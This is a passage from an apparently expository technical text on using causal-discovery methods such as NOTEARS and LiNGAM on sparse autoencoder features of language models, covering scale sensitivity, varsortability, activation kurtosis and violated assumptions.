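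The scale of an SAE feature is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying a feature's values by 3 and dividing its decoder column by 3 leaves the SAE's reconstruction unchanged. Doing this to B raises its variance to 0.176, above A's, and reverses the arrow. A convention such as decoder columns of length 1 fixes the units but gives no reason to expect equal noise variances. For example, if two weakly related features take the same value when they fire, but one fires on 10% of tokens and the other on 0.01%, their noise variances differ by a factor of about 900. Anyone who fits a DAG to SAE features, as Causal Concept Graphs does, has to deal with these differences in scale.

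Standardising the features, by dividing each by its standard deviation, removes the bias from firing rates but doesn't reveal the causal direction. In the example, both graphs then have a loss of 1.9375. The chain X → Y → Z from the first section already has variances of 1, and its loss is 1 + 0.36 + 0.75 = 2.11, the same as for the reversed chain and the fork.

Kaiser and Sipos describe an extreme case in which one variable is an exact multiple of another. Each predicts the other perfectly, so the data contain no information about direction, but NOTEARS still draws an arrow from the lower-variance variable to the higher-variance one. Two dictionary entries that always fire together in a fixed proportion would have this relationship.

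### Varsortability

NOTEARS did well in its developers' tests even though least squares follows variance. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, trace this to the simulated data. In most simulations each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus its own noise, so variance tends to increase along the causal order. They measure this tendency with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 is the value expected by chance.

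Researchers often draw the absolute values of the weights uniformly from 0.5 to 2 and choose the signs at random. About two thirds of the weights then exceed 1 in absolute value. When two variables are directly connected and have no other link between them, such a weight guarantees that the effect has more variance than the cause. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in the linear benchmarks that Reisach and colleagues simulated.

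To test how much of the success this could explain, they wrote a deliberately naive method called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance and then regresses each on all those before it, with a penalty that removes weak arrows. On raw data it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, a related method with a Gaussian likelihood. On standardised data NOTEARS and the equal-variance version of GOLEM got much worse, and sortnregress did no better than ordering the variables at random, because standardised variables all have the same variance.

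There is little reason to expect high varsortability in real data. Reisach and colleagues found a value of 0.57 on a set of protein measurements with a commonly accepted causal graph. Even when two variables share a unit, the effect may vary less than the cause. In their example, the cause is a player's distance from a dartboard and the effect is how far the dart lands from the target, both of which can be measured in centimetres.

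Standardising a simulated dataset doesn't remove every such clue. Take a chain in which all weights and noise variances are 1. The variances along it are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. Standardising doesn't change the correlations, so a rule that points the arrows towards the stronger correlations would orient this chain correctly. Reisach and colleagues show that such a rule does better than chance on randomly generated chains. A good score on standardised simulations can therefore still result from how the weights were drawn.

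### Choosing the graph by rescaling

In the benchmarks, the variables' scales happen to favor the true causal direction. Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, rescale the variables to favor any target graph they choose. They multiply the variables by constants until every effect in the target has more variance than its causes. In the chain X → Y → Z above, multiplying X by 3 and Y by 2 gives variances of 9, 4 and 1. The reversed chain then has a lower loss (7.24) than the true chain (11.19).

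All the attacks succeeded with three variables, 10,000 Gaussian observations and control over every variable's scale. But rescaling cannot create or remove a dependence. When an attack turned a chain into a collider at Y, NOTEARS also added an arrow between X and Z, because they are dependent in the data and a collider alone would make them independent. Attackers who could rescale only part of the data reversed a chain in at most 35% of trials, and never with a sparsity penalty of λ = 1.

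All of these tests used Gaussian noise, so no method could have found the direction from standardised data. Kaiser and Sipos generated 1,000 observations of four variables with uniform noise, which makes the direction identifiable even after standardisation. NOTEARS came close to the true graph on the raw data but reversed the arrow between two variables after standardisation, even with the sparsity penalty switched off. DirectLiNGAM found the true graph from both the raw and the standardised data.

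### Is variance the right explanation?

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, accept that standardisation ruins these methods but dispute the explanation. For two variables, increasing variance and a correct least-squares result are the same condition. For three they are not. In their counterexample (with the variables renamed),

X = e₁
Y = 0.5X + e₂
Z = X + 0.5Y + e₃

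and the disturbances have variances 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The variables have variances of 0.5, 1.125 and 1.53, so varsortability is a perfect 1. Yet the true graph has a loss of 2, and the graph with the arrow between Y and Z reversed has a loss of 1.92. The two-variable rule explains why, if one applies it to what remains after accounting for X. The remaining variance is 1 for Y and 0.75 for Z, so least squares puts Z first. NOTEARS returned the wrong graph in all 100 simulations, each with a million observations. Such cases don't need finely tuned numbers, as Ng and colleagues prove, and they also show that least squares can be right when varsortability is low. This counts against a conjecture by Seng and colleagues that the lowest loss always goes with a varsortability of 1.

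Ng and colleagues think the noise ratio, the largest noise variance divided by the smallest, is a better explanation. Standardising divides each variable's noise by that variable's standard deviation, so noise variances that were equal become unequal. In simulated graphs with 50 variables and an average degree of 4, standardisation raised the noise ratio from 1 to about 2,079, far outside any guarantee from Loh and Bühlmann's theorem. When Ng and colleagues raised the ratio directly, without standardising, NOTEARS became less accurate. On smaller graphs, an exact search for the lowest loss also became less accurate, so the problem lies in the loss and a better optimiser would not fix it.

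This correction to the theory seems right, but it doesn't weaken the practical warning, because an analyst who doesn't know the noise variances cannot check either condition. Loh and Bühlmann's bound is also only a sufficient condition, so a large noise ratio removes the guarantee but doesn't mean the result is wrong.

The program can instead estimate a separate noise variance for each variable. This restores the Gaussian log-likelihood, which gradient methods optimise badly. Ng and colleagues tried the version of GOLEM that does this on 50 variables with a million observations, a noise ratio of 2 and a varsortability of 0.97. The structural Hamming distance (the number of arrows to add, remove or reverse) between GOLEM's output and the true equivalence class was 120, whereas an empty graph would have scored 50. PC scored 1.6, and a fast version of GES scored 0.6. GOLEM did well when it started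 from the GES solution, which suggests that it otherwise gets stuck in local optima.

A non-Gaussian likelihood had the same problem. With 15 variables, Laplace noise and a million observations, a NOTEARS variant based on ICA had a distance of 1.9 when it assumed equal noise variances and 26.4 when it did not. DirectLiNGAM, which does not assume equal variances, had a distance of 1.0.

### How large the drop is

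*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* compares raw and standardised data across twelve methods. Its linear data have Gaussian noise with equal variances, the best possible case for least squares. These are the average structural Hamming distances for ten variables and 2,000 observations, in random graphs and in scale-free graphs, where a few variables have most of the connections:

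| Method | Random, raw | Random, standardised | Scale-free, raw | Scale-free, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 18.0 | 1.3 | 13.4 |
| DAGMA | 1.2 | 17.9 | 0.8 | 10.5 |
| GES | 13.8 | 13.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| PC | 12.4 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The random graphs have about 20 arrows, so an empty graph would score about 20, and NOTEARS on standardised data does barely better. The scoring somewhat favours GES and PC because it counts their undirected edges as correctly directed. NOTEARS and DAGMA also benefit, because the researchers chose the sparsity penalty that worked best on each dataset. DirectLiNGAM did poorly on both raw and standardised data (19.6 and 21.8 on the random graphs), as expected with Gaussian noise.

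Replacing the linear fits with neural networks doesn't remove the sensitivity to scale. On data generated by neural networks, the neural version of NOTEARS went from 8.1 to 18.2 after standardisation. CAM, whose Gaussian score uses logarithms, stayed at 12.4.

This suggests an easy check for any graph over SAE features, which is to multiply each feature by its own random constant and rerun the method. Any arrows that reverse depend on the units. The sparsity penalty also depends on the units, even if the rest of the loss is scale-free. Multiplying a cause by 10 divides its weight by 10, which reduces the penalty for keeping the arrow by the same factor.

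The robustness study mentions recent work on losses that make linear gradient methods insensitive to the scale of the variables. With a Gaussian likelihood, such a loss can at best recover the equivalence class, so finding the remaining edge directions still requires experiments, known noise variances or a method that uses non-Gaussian disturbances.

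## How non-Gaussian neural network activations are

LiNGAM needs clearly non-Gaussian disturbances to find the causal directions that covariances can't determine. Language model features look like good candidates, since most are inactive nearly all the time and occasionally take a large value. But networks add features together at every layer, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a Gaussian. A single feature can therefore be far from Gaussian while most directions in the same activation space are close to Gaussian. It is unclear whether the disturbances are distributed more like single features or more like most directions.

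### Sparse features and their sums

Take a feature that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its excess kurtosis is

1/(p(1 − p)) − 6

| Share of tokens where the feature is on | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | −2 | 0.25 | 5.1 | 95 | 995 | 9,995 |

(It passes through 0 at about 21%, although an on/off variable is never Gaussian, so a value near 0 doesn't prove much by itself.)

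Now add several features together. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, work out the case of independent terms that all have variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis κ. If the squared weights aᵢ² add up to 1, the excess kurtosis of the sum is

κ Σᵢ aᵢ⁴

This follows because the fourth cumulants of independent terms add up, and multiplying a term by a weight multiplies its fourth cumulant by the fourth power of that weight. With 100 equal weights, every aᵢ² is 1/100 and the sum's excess kurtosis is κ/100. An equally weighted sum of 100 independent features that are each on 1% of the time therefore has an excess kurtosis of only 0.95.

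For rare on/off features with equal weights, the excess kurtosis of the sum is about 1 divided by the average number of features that are on at once. In the example, that average is 1. With 10 to 150 active features per token, as in the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, the excess kurtosis would be between 0.007 and 0.1. Random weights make it about three times larger, because Σaᵢ⁴ averages 3/(d + 2) for a random unit vector in d dimensions, compared with 1/d for equal weights. Even so, a random direction through many sparse features should look almost Gaussian.

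A direction that lines up with one of the 100 features is less Gaussian. If that feature contributes half of the variance and the other 99 share the rest, the excess kurtosis is about 24. If it contributes a tenth, the excess kurtosis is 1.7. Non-Gaussian directions are therefore those dominated by one or a few features.

All of this assumes the features are independent. A quantity that affects every direction at once, such as the length of the activation vector, can undo the averaging. Suppose activations are exactly Gaussian except that one token in a thousand has a vector ten times as long. Every direction, even a random one, then has an excess kurtosis of about 24 because of vector length, not features. Real transformers do have rare tokens with very long vectors, so a measurement has to account for them first.

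### Random, SAE and ICA directions in three models

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, measured how non-Gaussian activations are in Qwen 3.5 2B Base, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. For each model, they recorded the residual stream after every layer at one million token positions, taken from documents cut off at 1,024 tokens. They divided each activation vector by its length, which removes the effect of unusually long vectors. They then projected the vectors onto a direction and calculated the excess kurtosis of the million resulting numbers.

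In all three models, activations along random directions (32,768 per layer) were close to Gaussian. Kurtosis was clearly higher along the decoder directions of publicly available SAEs, and highest along the directions that ICA found. These comparisons use the median direction in each layer, so they don't show how many individual SAE or ICA directions are nearly Gaussian.

ICA predictably found the most non-Gaussian directions, since it searches for them. The SAE result is more informative because the SAE's training loss has no kurtosis term, yet the learned directions are still more non-Gaussian than random ones. We would expect this if the activations are sums of sparse features and the SAE has found some of them.

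The ICA directions also tend to mean something. Annotators looked at 150 randomly chosen components, 50 per model, and gave 127 of them a label with high confidence. A second annotator then wrote prompts that should or shouldn't activate each of the 127. The prompts supported 121 of the labels and partly supported the other 6. For example, one GPT-2 component responds to the word "after". Its score was about −22 on that word in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", and −1 when "when" took its place. (The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary.)

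In *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, Musil and Mareček (2024) found interpretable components by running ICA on vectors from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, using one vector for each of 250,000 words. More than 20 of the larger model's 512 components were specific to particular languages. So the approach isn't limited to small models, although isolated words are an easier case than running text.

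### Local features have heavier tails

Liu and Han give the kurtosis of four GPT-2 components whose labels they tested with prompts:

| What the component responds to | Layer | Excess kurtosis | Tokens of context needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "after" | 0 | 298 | 1.0 |
| Scientific citations | 7 | 33 | 2.0 |
| Video-game language | 10 | 31 | 3.2 |
| Repetition of an earlier section heading | 8 | 23 | 7.7 |

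An on/off feature has an excess kurtosis of 298 if it is on for about 0.3% of tokens, and 23 if it is on for about 3.6%.

The last column comes from a test of how much preceding text a component depends on. Liu and Han took passages that activated the component strongly and fed the model only the final token, then the final two, and so on, up to 11. They recorded how many tokens it took for the component to be among the 15 strongest again with its original sign. Across all components, those with higher kurtosis needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Liu and Han attribute this to components tied to one word or phrase being sharply selective, while those that respond to a topic do so more gradually over a longer stretch.

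This is somewhat inconvenient for causal discovery, because features that depend on a whole passage tend to be less non-Gaussian than word detectors, but the relations between them are probably more interesting. Still, the strength of the directional signal in the pairwise cumulant rule is proportional to the kurtosis of the cause, and a kurtosis of 23 is nearly four times the value of 6 in the worked example with the three-valued variable.

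In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues found a weak link between kurtosis and interpretability. They trained SAEs on two small Pythia models. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each feature, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict where the feature would fire. More accurate predictions gave the feature a higher interpretability score. The correlation between this score and the kurtosis of the feature's activations is 0.24 in the paper's text but 0.15 in its table. Even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the scores.

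Cunningham and colleagues use the central-limit argument to explain why a real feature stands out by its heavy tail. Along any direction, other active features interfere, and their combined interference should be roughly Gaussian. The researchers think this is also why ICA did best among the alternatives they compared with SAEs. By layer 4 of the model, ICA's components were about as interpretable as the SAE's.

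### Layers where ICA does not converge

The standard ICA algorithm stops when every component has stabilized. With a million tokens of raw GPT-2 activations, Liu and Han achieved this in only 2 of 12 layers. Dividing each activation vector by its length raised the number to 8, and also accepting layers in which 95% of the components had stabilized raised it to 10. When a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

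More data didn't solve the problem. On raw activations, the strict rule accepted 7 layers with 100,000 tokens but only 2 with a million. The cause seems to be the search or the data themselves, as it was when ICA-LiNGAM failed to improve with larger simulated samples.

A few unstable components do little harm to a list of interpretable directions, but they matter more for ICA-LiNGAM because it has to match a row of the unmixing matrix to every variable. If 5% of the rows are unreliable, some variables have equations that can't be trusted, and the errors can spread to the estimated causal order of the other variables. The matching is impossible when there are half as many components as variables.

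Unusually long vectors must contribute to the failures to converge, because row normalisation helped. Nearly Gaussian directions may also contribute. ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources, so its search among nearly Gaussian directions could drift indefinitely. If so, the failure to converge is a sign that LiNGAM's requirement of non-Gaussian disturbances doesn't hold. DirectLiNGAM would avoid the convergence problem but would get no more information from those directions.

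### Projections and SAE outputs

Liu and Han report the kurtosis of activation vectors projected onto SAE decoder directions, which is a different quantity from the kurtosis of SAE features. The projection gives a positive or negative number at every token. A feature's value comes from the encoder, whose cut-off sets it to exactly zero on most tokens. In the SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues, the encoder and decoder share the same directions, so the two quantities differ only by the bias and the cut-off. In many other SAEs, the encoder and decoder directions also differ.

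The projection of activations onto a sparse feature's direction can look much more Gaussian than the feature itself, because it also contains interference from other features. Suppose that a feature is on for 1% of tokens and that the interference is Gaussian. If the feature's value when on is 5 times the standard deviation of the interference, the projection has an excess kurtosis of 3.7. If it is 10 times, the excess kurtosis is 23.5. A cut-off that removed the interference perfectly would raise it to 95 in either case.

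The cut-off can also have the opposite effect and make a Gaussian projection look non-Gaussian. If a projection is exactly Gaussian and contains no sparse feature, setting its negative values to zero gives an excess kurtosis of 2.4, as Ji and colleagues calculate. Raising the cut-off so that only the top 1% of values exceed it, then subtracting it from those values and setting the rest to zero, gives about 450. An SAE that fires rarely will therefore have outputs with very high kurtosis, however the activations are distributed.

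The projections are better evidence that the activation space contains non-Gaussian directions, because the measurement doesn't create the heavy tails. But LiNGAM run on SAE outputs uses the thresholded values. Their kurtosis will be high enough for LiNGAM, though a variable that is exactly zero on most tokens causes other problems for a linear model.

### Kurtosis across the coordinates of one vector

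Papers on model compression also often report kurtosis, sometimes in the thousands, but they usually compute it over a different sample, the coordinates of one token's activation vector at one layer. A high value then means that a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. These coordinates, called outlier channels, make activations harder to store with few bits.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) calculate kurtosis in this way without subtracting 3, so a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. Changing the attention mechanism and the optimiser reduced their models' kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1. In a comparison of optimisers, kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp and about 3 with plain gradient descent. Adam and RMSProp keep separate running statistics for each parameter, so training depends on the choice of coordinate axes. The same channels were outliers for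 every input, and Kaul and colleagues suspect that these outliers are meaningless by-products of the optimiser.

Kurtosis across coordinates has little bearing on LiNGAM, as such a channel shows. If one coordinate equals 100 at every token and the others are around 1, the kurtosis across coordinates is huge, but that coordinate is constant across tokens and subtracting the mean removes it. More generally, kurtosis across coordinates depends on the choice of basis. A rotation of the residual stream that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged can spread an outlier channel over all the coordinates and bring this kurtosis close to the Gaussian value. The rotation doesn't change a feature's kurtosis across tokens, because the feature's direction rotates too.

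Zhou and Bordelon (2026), in *Sliding Networks*, provide an example from a GPT-2-style model that they trained with Muon, an optimiser that doesn't favour particular coordinate axes. They measured excess kurtosis across coordinates at several points in the first block, for eight texts with two token positions each. These are the medians:

| Vector | Before training | After 4,500 updates |
|---|---|---|
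| Hidden units of the MLP, before the nonlinearity | 0.03 | 54.8 |
| Hidden units of the MLP, after the nonlinearity | 3.1 | 138 |
| Output of the MLP | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Residual stream after the block | 0.01 | −0.12 |

The hidden units became strongly non-Gaussian, but the residual stream that receives their output did not. (The first block is an extreme case. Over all twelve blocks, the median before the nonlinearity was 0.51.) Each of the 768 output coordinates is a weighted sum of the same 3,072 hidden values, with different weights. For a given token the hidden values are fixed, so the Gaussian spread across coordinates comes only from differences in the weights. This spread doesn't imply that the features in the residual stream are Gaussian across tokens, and an outlier channel doesn't imply that they are non-Gaussian.

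Ji and colleagues report the largest values. In a standard 24-layer transformer trained with AdamW, they found an excess kurtosis of 73,998 at layer 8, 40,527 at layer 16 and 553 at layer 22. Each activation vector in this model has 768 coordinates, so the excess kurtosis of a single vector can't exceed about 763, which it reaches when one coordinate differs and all the others are equal. The first two figures must therefore involve many tokens. They probably pool all tokens and coordinates, since Ji and colleagues wanted to compress whole arrays of activations. Pooling mixes outlier channels, vectors with large norms and sparse features, so the combined kurtosis doesn't show how non-Gaussian a particular feature is.

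Ji and colleagues also trained a transformer without residual connections, so each layer replaces the vector instead of adding to it. Its excess kurtosis at layer 16 was 0.26, and its accuracy was slightly lower. Their explanation again uses the formula for sums. Without residual connections, each new coordinate mixes hundreds of old ones, and the kurtosis falls by a factor of hundreds. Residual connections keep the old value in the sum, so the kurtosis falls only by a factor of four if a layer adds an independent, nearly Gaussian term of equal variance. Heavy tails can therefore persist for several layers in an ordinary transformer, although they would still fade if nothing renewed them.

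| Work | What the sample consists of | Relevance to LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | one direction, across tokens | direct, for features before any regression |
| Cunningham and colleagues | one SAE feature, across tokens | direct, for features before any regression |
| Kaul and colleagues | one vector, across coordinates | none |
| Zhou and Bordelon | one vector, across coordinates | none |
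| Ji and colleagues | probably tokens and coordinates together | indirect at best |

### What is left after regression on the causes

Even kurtosis across tokens doesn't measure exactly what LiNGAM needs. The theorem requires non-Gaussian disturbances, and a feature's distribution across tokens, its marginal distribution, combines its own disturbance with the effects of its causes. The feature can inherit all of its heavy tail from upstream. Consider

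X = e₁
Y = 0.8X + e₂
Z = 0.4X + 0.5Y + e₃

where X is an on/off feature that is on for 1% of tokens, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Let e₂ and e₃ be Gaussian with variances 0.36 and 0.27, so that Y and Z also have variance 1. The total effect of X is 0.8 on both Y and Z, which gives each of them an excess kurtosis of 0.8⁴ × 95, or about 39. That is more than three of the four ICA components above.

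Yet no method can tell from these data whether Y causes Z or Z causes Y. The model

X = u₁
Z = 0.8X + u₂
Y = 0.4X + 0.5Z + u₃

with the same variances produces exactly the same joint distribution. Once one accounts for X, what remains of Y and Z is a pair of Gaussian variables, and the tie between two Gaussian variables returns. The direction of the arrows that leave X is still identifiable. The arrow between Y and Z is not, however heavy their tails are.

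Conversely, a feature can look almost Gaussian even when its disturbance is strongly non-Gaussian. If the disturbance has an excess kurtosis of 95 but supplies only a tenth of the feature's variance, and the rest is Gaussian, the feature has an excess kurtosis of 0.95.

Disturbances appear in a network only when someone regresses a later feature on a limited list of earlier ones, because the network's own equations have none. With a linear regression, the disturbance contains everything the regression misses: features that aren't on the list, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and any nonlinear effects of the listed features.

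If this remainder consists of many small, independent contributions, the central-limit argument applies in full. Suppose 1,000 omitted features have equal weight and are each on for 1% of tokens. About ten are then on at any time, and their sum has an excess kurtosis of about 0.1. By the earlier estimate, finding the direction between two features with a correlation of 0.1 would then require about half a million independent observations. If tokens within a document are as correlated as in the earlier example, that means about 25 million tokens. This is feasible for a handful of features, but Liu and Han's sample of a million tokens would be far too small.

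The omitted features may not contribute equally, however. If one of them supplies half of the disturbance's variance, the excess kurtosis is again in the twenties. Adding that feature to the listed causes would then make the disturbance more Gaussian, so a more complete graph can be harder to orient. If the omitted features also influence the listed causes, the disturbance is no longer independent of those causes, which violates a separate LiNGAM assumption.

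The ICA results would describe disturbances if a set of features, read linearly from one layer and equal in number to its dimensions, followed the LiNGAM model exactly. ICA gives the same sources for any invertible linear mixture of them, so running it on the layer would return the model's disturbances. The high kurtosis of the typical ICA direction would then mean that the typical disturbance is strongly non-Gaussian, which suits LiNGAM. But ICA returns the most non-Gaussian directions it can find whether or not the model is true. Liu and Han also fitted each layer separately, so their components don't show what remains of a feature in layer 12 after accounting for features in layer 5. The argument also doesn't cover an SAE dictionary, which has more features than the layer has dimensions and passes them through a cut-off.

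The kurtosis figures from Liu and Han and from Cunningham and colleagues thus make non-Gaussian disturbances plausible but don't establish them. To test for them directly, one could choose features in a later layer, use patching to find the earlier features that affect them, regress the later features on the earlier ones, and measure the residuals on held-out documents. It would be sensible to report both excess kurtosis and negentropy, which Ji and colleagues use as a second measure. Negentropy is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance minus the entropy of the variable, and it is zero only for a Gaussian.

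The number of nearly Gaussian residuals would matter more than how non-Gaussian the median residual is. LiNGAM allows at most one Gaussian disturbance. If 20 out of 500 residuals are indistinguishable from Gaussian, the arrows between those 20 features may have no identifiable direction, as with Y and Z, even though the other 480 are strongly non-Gaussian.

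## Where a network breaks LiNGAM's assumptions

LiNGAM assumes that the disturbances are non-Gaussian, have nonzero variance, and are independent of one another. It also assumes linear effects, no hidden common causes, and no cycles in the causal graph. Statisticians have found ways to relax most of these assumptions, though rarely all at once, and mostly for models with about ten variables or fewer.

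A transformer usually satisfies the last requirement, because its features never influence an earlier layer or an earlier token. The exception is when the model generates text, because a feature in layer 12 can then influence the next token, and through it a feature in layer 5. If the data are pooled over tokens, with one column per feature, these two features may therefore form a cycle.

### A forward pass has no noise

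Apart from rounding, a network computes the same activations every time it reads the same text. All the randomness in a table of activations comes from the choice of text. Take a feature in layer 12 that is a linear reading of the residual stream along a direction w. Since each layer adds its output to the stream,

w·h₁₂ = w·h₅ + w·(outputs of layers 6 to 12)

If an analyst lists every term on the right-hand side of the equation as a cause, the disturbance is zero on every token. LiNGAM then fails because there are fewer independent sources than variables, so the matrix ICA should invert has no inverse.

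Any terms the analyst leaves out become the disturbance. Suppose z = 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are on/off features of an earlier layer, each on for 1% of tokens, with a correlation of 0.6. Regressing z on f₁ alone gives a slope of 0.8, of which 0.5 is the true effect of f₁ and 0.3 comes from f₂. Turning f₁ on by patching would raise z by only 0.5. The disturbance, here the regression residual, is uncorrelated with f₁ because it averages zero whether f₁ is on or off. But it is far from independent of f₁, since its variance is about 60 times larger when f₁ is on, because f₂ is then on about 60% of the time instead of 0.4%.

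Features of the same text are rarely independent, because its language, topic and genre can each affect many of them. f₂ is strongly non-Gaussian, but it would also have to be independent of f₁ to be a valid disturbance.

### Models that allow exact relations

Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, study linear models in which a variable needs no noise of its own. Each variable is a weighted sum of earlier variables and of independent sources:

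xᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ + Σₖ bᵢₖsₖ

In ordinary LiNGAM, every variable has one source that appears in no other equation. Here two variables may share a source, which then acts as a hidden common cause. A variable may also have no source of its own, which can make it an exact function of the others. The main restriction is that an effect must contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks.

For example, let x₁ = s₁, x₂ = s₂ and x₃ = 2x₁ + 3x₂, so that x₁ and x₂ completely determine x₃. If the sources s₁ and s₂ are non-Gaussian, ICA can still find how much of each source every variable contains, up to the scale of the sources. The algorithm treats x₁ and x₂ as possible parents of x₃ because each contains some but not all of x₃'s sources. Of the two, only x₁ contains s₁, so dividing the weight of s₁ in x₃ by its weight in x₁ gives the effect of x₁ on x₃, which is 2. The same calculation with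 s₂ gives 3 for x₂.

Yang and colleagues prove that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for recovering the graph, except when coefficients take special values. The unique components condition requires that a source that singles out one possible parent not also enter the effect directly. A possible parent that no source singles out must share no direct source with the effect. The marriage condition requires any n possible parents to contain at least n different sources between them.

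Adding x₄ = x₃ + s₃ to the example breaks the marriage condition, because x₄ has three possible parents that contain only two sources between them. Since x₃ always equals 2x₁ + 3x₂, we can't tell from the data whether x₁ and x₂ influence x₄ directly or through x₃. Linear readings of a residual stream have the same problem once they outnumber its dimensions.

The unique components condition is the harder one to accept for features of the same layer. When x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₂, the equation x₃ = 2s₁ + 3s₂, with no arrows between the variables, produces the same data as x₃ = 2x₁ + 3x₂. If s₁ and s₂ are quantities in an earlier layer and the three variables are features computed from them, the version without arrows is correct. But that version violates the condition, so the algorithm would draw two false arrows, from x₁ and x₂ to x₃.

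Yang and colleagues remark that observations of only two variables still can't reveal the direction of an exact linear relation. Nonlinear relations can be easier, and *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (2012) belongs to a line of work that orients such pairs by assuming that the function carries no information about the cause's distribution. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1 and y = x². The density of y is 1/(2√y), which is highest near 0, where the curve is flattest. The effect's density therefore depends on the function's slope, while the cause's density doesn't. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so it doesn't create this asymmetry.

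In simulations with 5 to 10 variables, the algorithm by Yang and colleagues was more accurate than ICA-LiNGAM and DirectLiNGAM on data from this kind of model, even when the two conditions failed. They suggest that the older methods draw arrows between variables that only share a source. Their method depends heavily on how well ICA recovers the sources, and this recovery was already a problem in several layers of GPT-2.

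Exact relations also mislead methods that test for conditional independence, such as PC. If Y is an exact function of X in the chain X → Y → Z, knowing X means knowing Y. Y and Z are therefore independent given X, and PC deletes the true edge Y → Z. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, encounter exact relations when pooling several datasets, because a dataset's label determines everything that is constant within it, such as the altitude of a river catchment. Their method first links the measured constants to the other variables and adds the label afterwards, which works because they know in advance which relations are exact.

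### Two features that read the same state

Let h be a quantity in an earlier layer, and let two features of one later layer both depend on it:

x = ah + u
y = bh + v

Here h, u and v are independent, and h, x and y each have variance 1. Neither feature influences the other. Their correlation is ab, and the rules for cumulants give

cum(x,x,x,y) = a³bκ
cum(x,y,y,y) = ab³κ

where κ is the excess kurtosis of h. The terms u and v drop out because each appears in only one of the features. The difference between the two cumulants is

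ab(a² − b²)κ

For positive a, b and κ, the difference is positive if a is larger than b. Hyvärinen and Smith multiply the difference by the correlation, so their rule returns a²b²(a² − b²)κ, and the signs of a and b no longer matter. When κ is positive, the rule always labels the feature that tracks h more closely as the cause.

The false signal can be nearly as strong as a real one. If h is an on/off quantity that is on for 1% of tokens (so κ is 95), a is 0.9, b is 0.6, and u and v are Gaussian, the rule returns 12.5. A real arrow from x to y, with the same correlation and the same kurtosis of x, would give 12.9. In an SAE, one feature may track h better only because its encoder direction picks up less interference. Retraining the SAE could make the other feature track h better, which would reverse the inferred arrow.

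If a is exactly 1, this is the earlier case in which x copies h and every check on the two variables succeeds. For smaller a, the cumulants contain evidence against the arrow:

| Cumulant | x,x,x,x | x,x,x,y | x,x,y,y | x,y,y,y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 62.3 | 41.6 | 27.7 | 18.5 |

Each value is b/a, or 0.67, times the one before. If x caused y, replacing an x by a y would multiply the cumulant by the regression slope, which is ab, or 0.54. The mismatch rules out a model with only an arrow from x to y. But the two ratios get closer as x becomes a cleaner detector. At a = 0.99 they are 0.61 and 0.59, and telling them apart would take a lot of data.

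Two features from different layers can also share a cause, because the residual stream carries the output of earlier layers forward. If features in layers 5 and 12 both read something that layer 3 wrote, they will be correlated even if the layer 12 feature reads it directly from the stream. Fixing the order of the layers prevents LiNGAM from reversing an arrow, but it can still draw a false one from layer 5 to layer 12. Patching the layer 5 feature would show that it has no effect on the layer 12 feature.

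### LiNGAM with hidden variables

Latent-variable LiNGAM adds hidden variables to the linear equations. Any such model has an equivalent standard form in which the hidden variables are independent, have no causes and each influence at least two observed variables. A hidden variable whose effects all pass through one observed variable does no harm, because it can be treated as part of that variable's disturbance.

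There are now more sources than observed variables, a case called overcomplete ICA. If the sources are non-Gaussian and no two columns of the mixing matrix are proportional, the columns are still identifiable up to order and scale. *Learning Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models in the Presence of Latent Variables* (Salehkaleybar, Ghassami and colleagues, 2019) shows how to read the causal order from the zeros in this matrix. A causal path runs from x to y exactly when y contains all the sources of x and at least one more, because every source in x reaches y along the path and y also has a source that x lacks. In the shared-cause example, u appears only in x and v only in y, so neither variable causes the other.

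This argument needs the faithfulness assumption, which LiNGAM without hidden variables could do without. Suppose L is hidden and

X = L + e₁
Y = 0.3X − 0.3L + e₂

Substituting gives Y = 0.3e₁ + e₂. We could equally call e₁ the hidden variable and L the disturbance of X. The hidden variable then influences both X and Y, and no arrow runs from X to Y. Both versions produce the same data, and only the assumption that effects don't cancel rules out the first. Trained networks may not satisfy this assumption, because a later layer could learn to remove what an earlier one added.

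The size of an effect may remain ambiguous even if nothing cancels. With Y = 0.5X + 0.3L + e₂ and X as before, Y contains 0.8L and 0.5e₁. Exchanging the roles of L and e₁ gives

Y = 0.8X − 0.3e₁ + e₂

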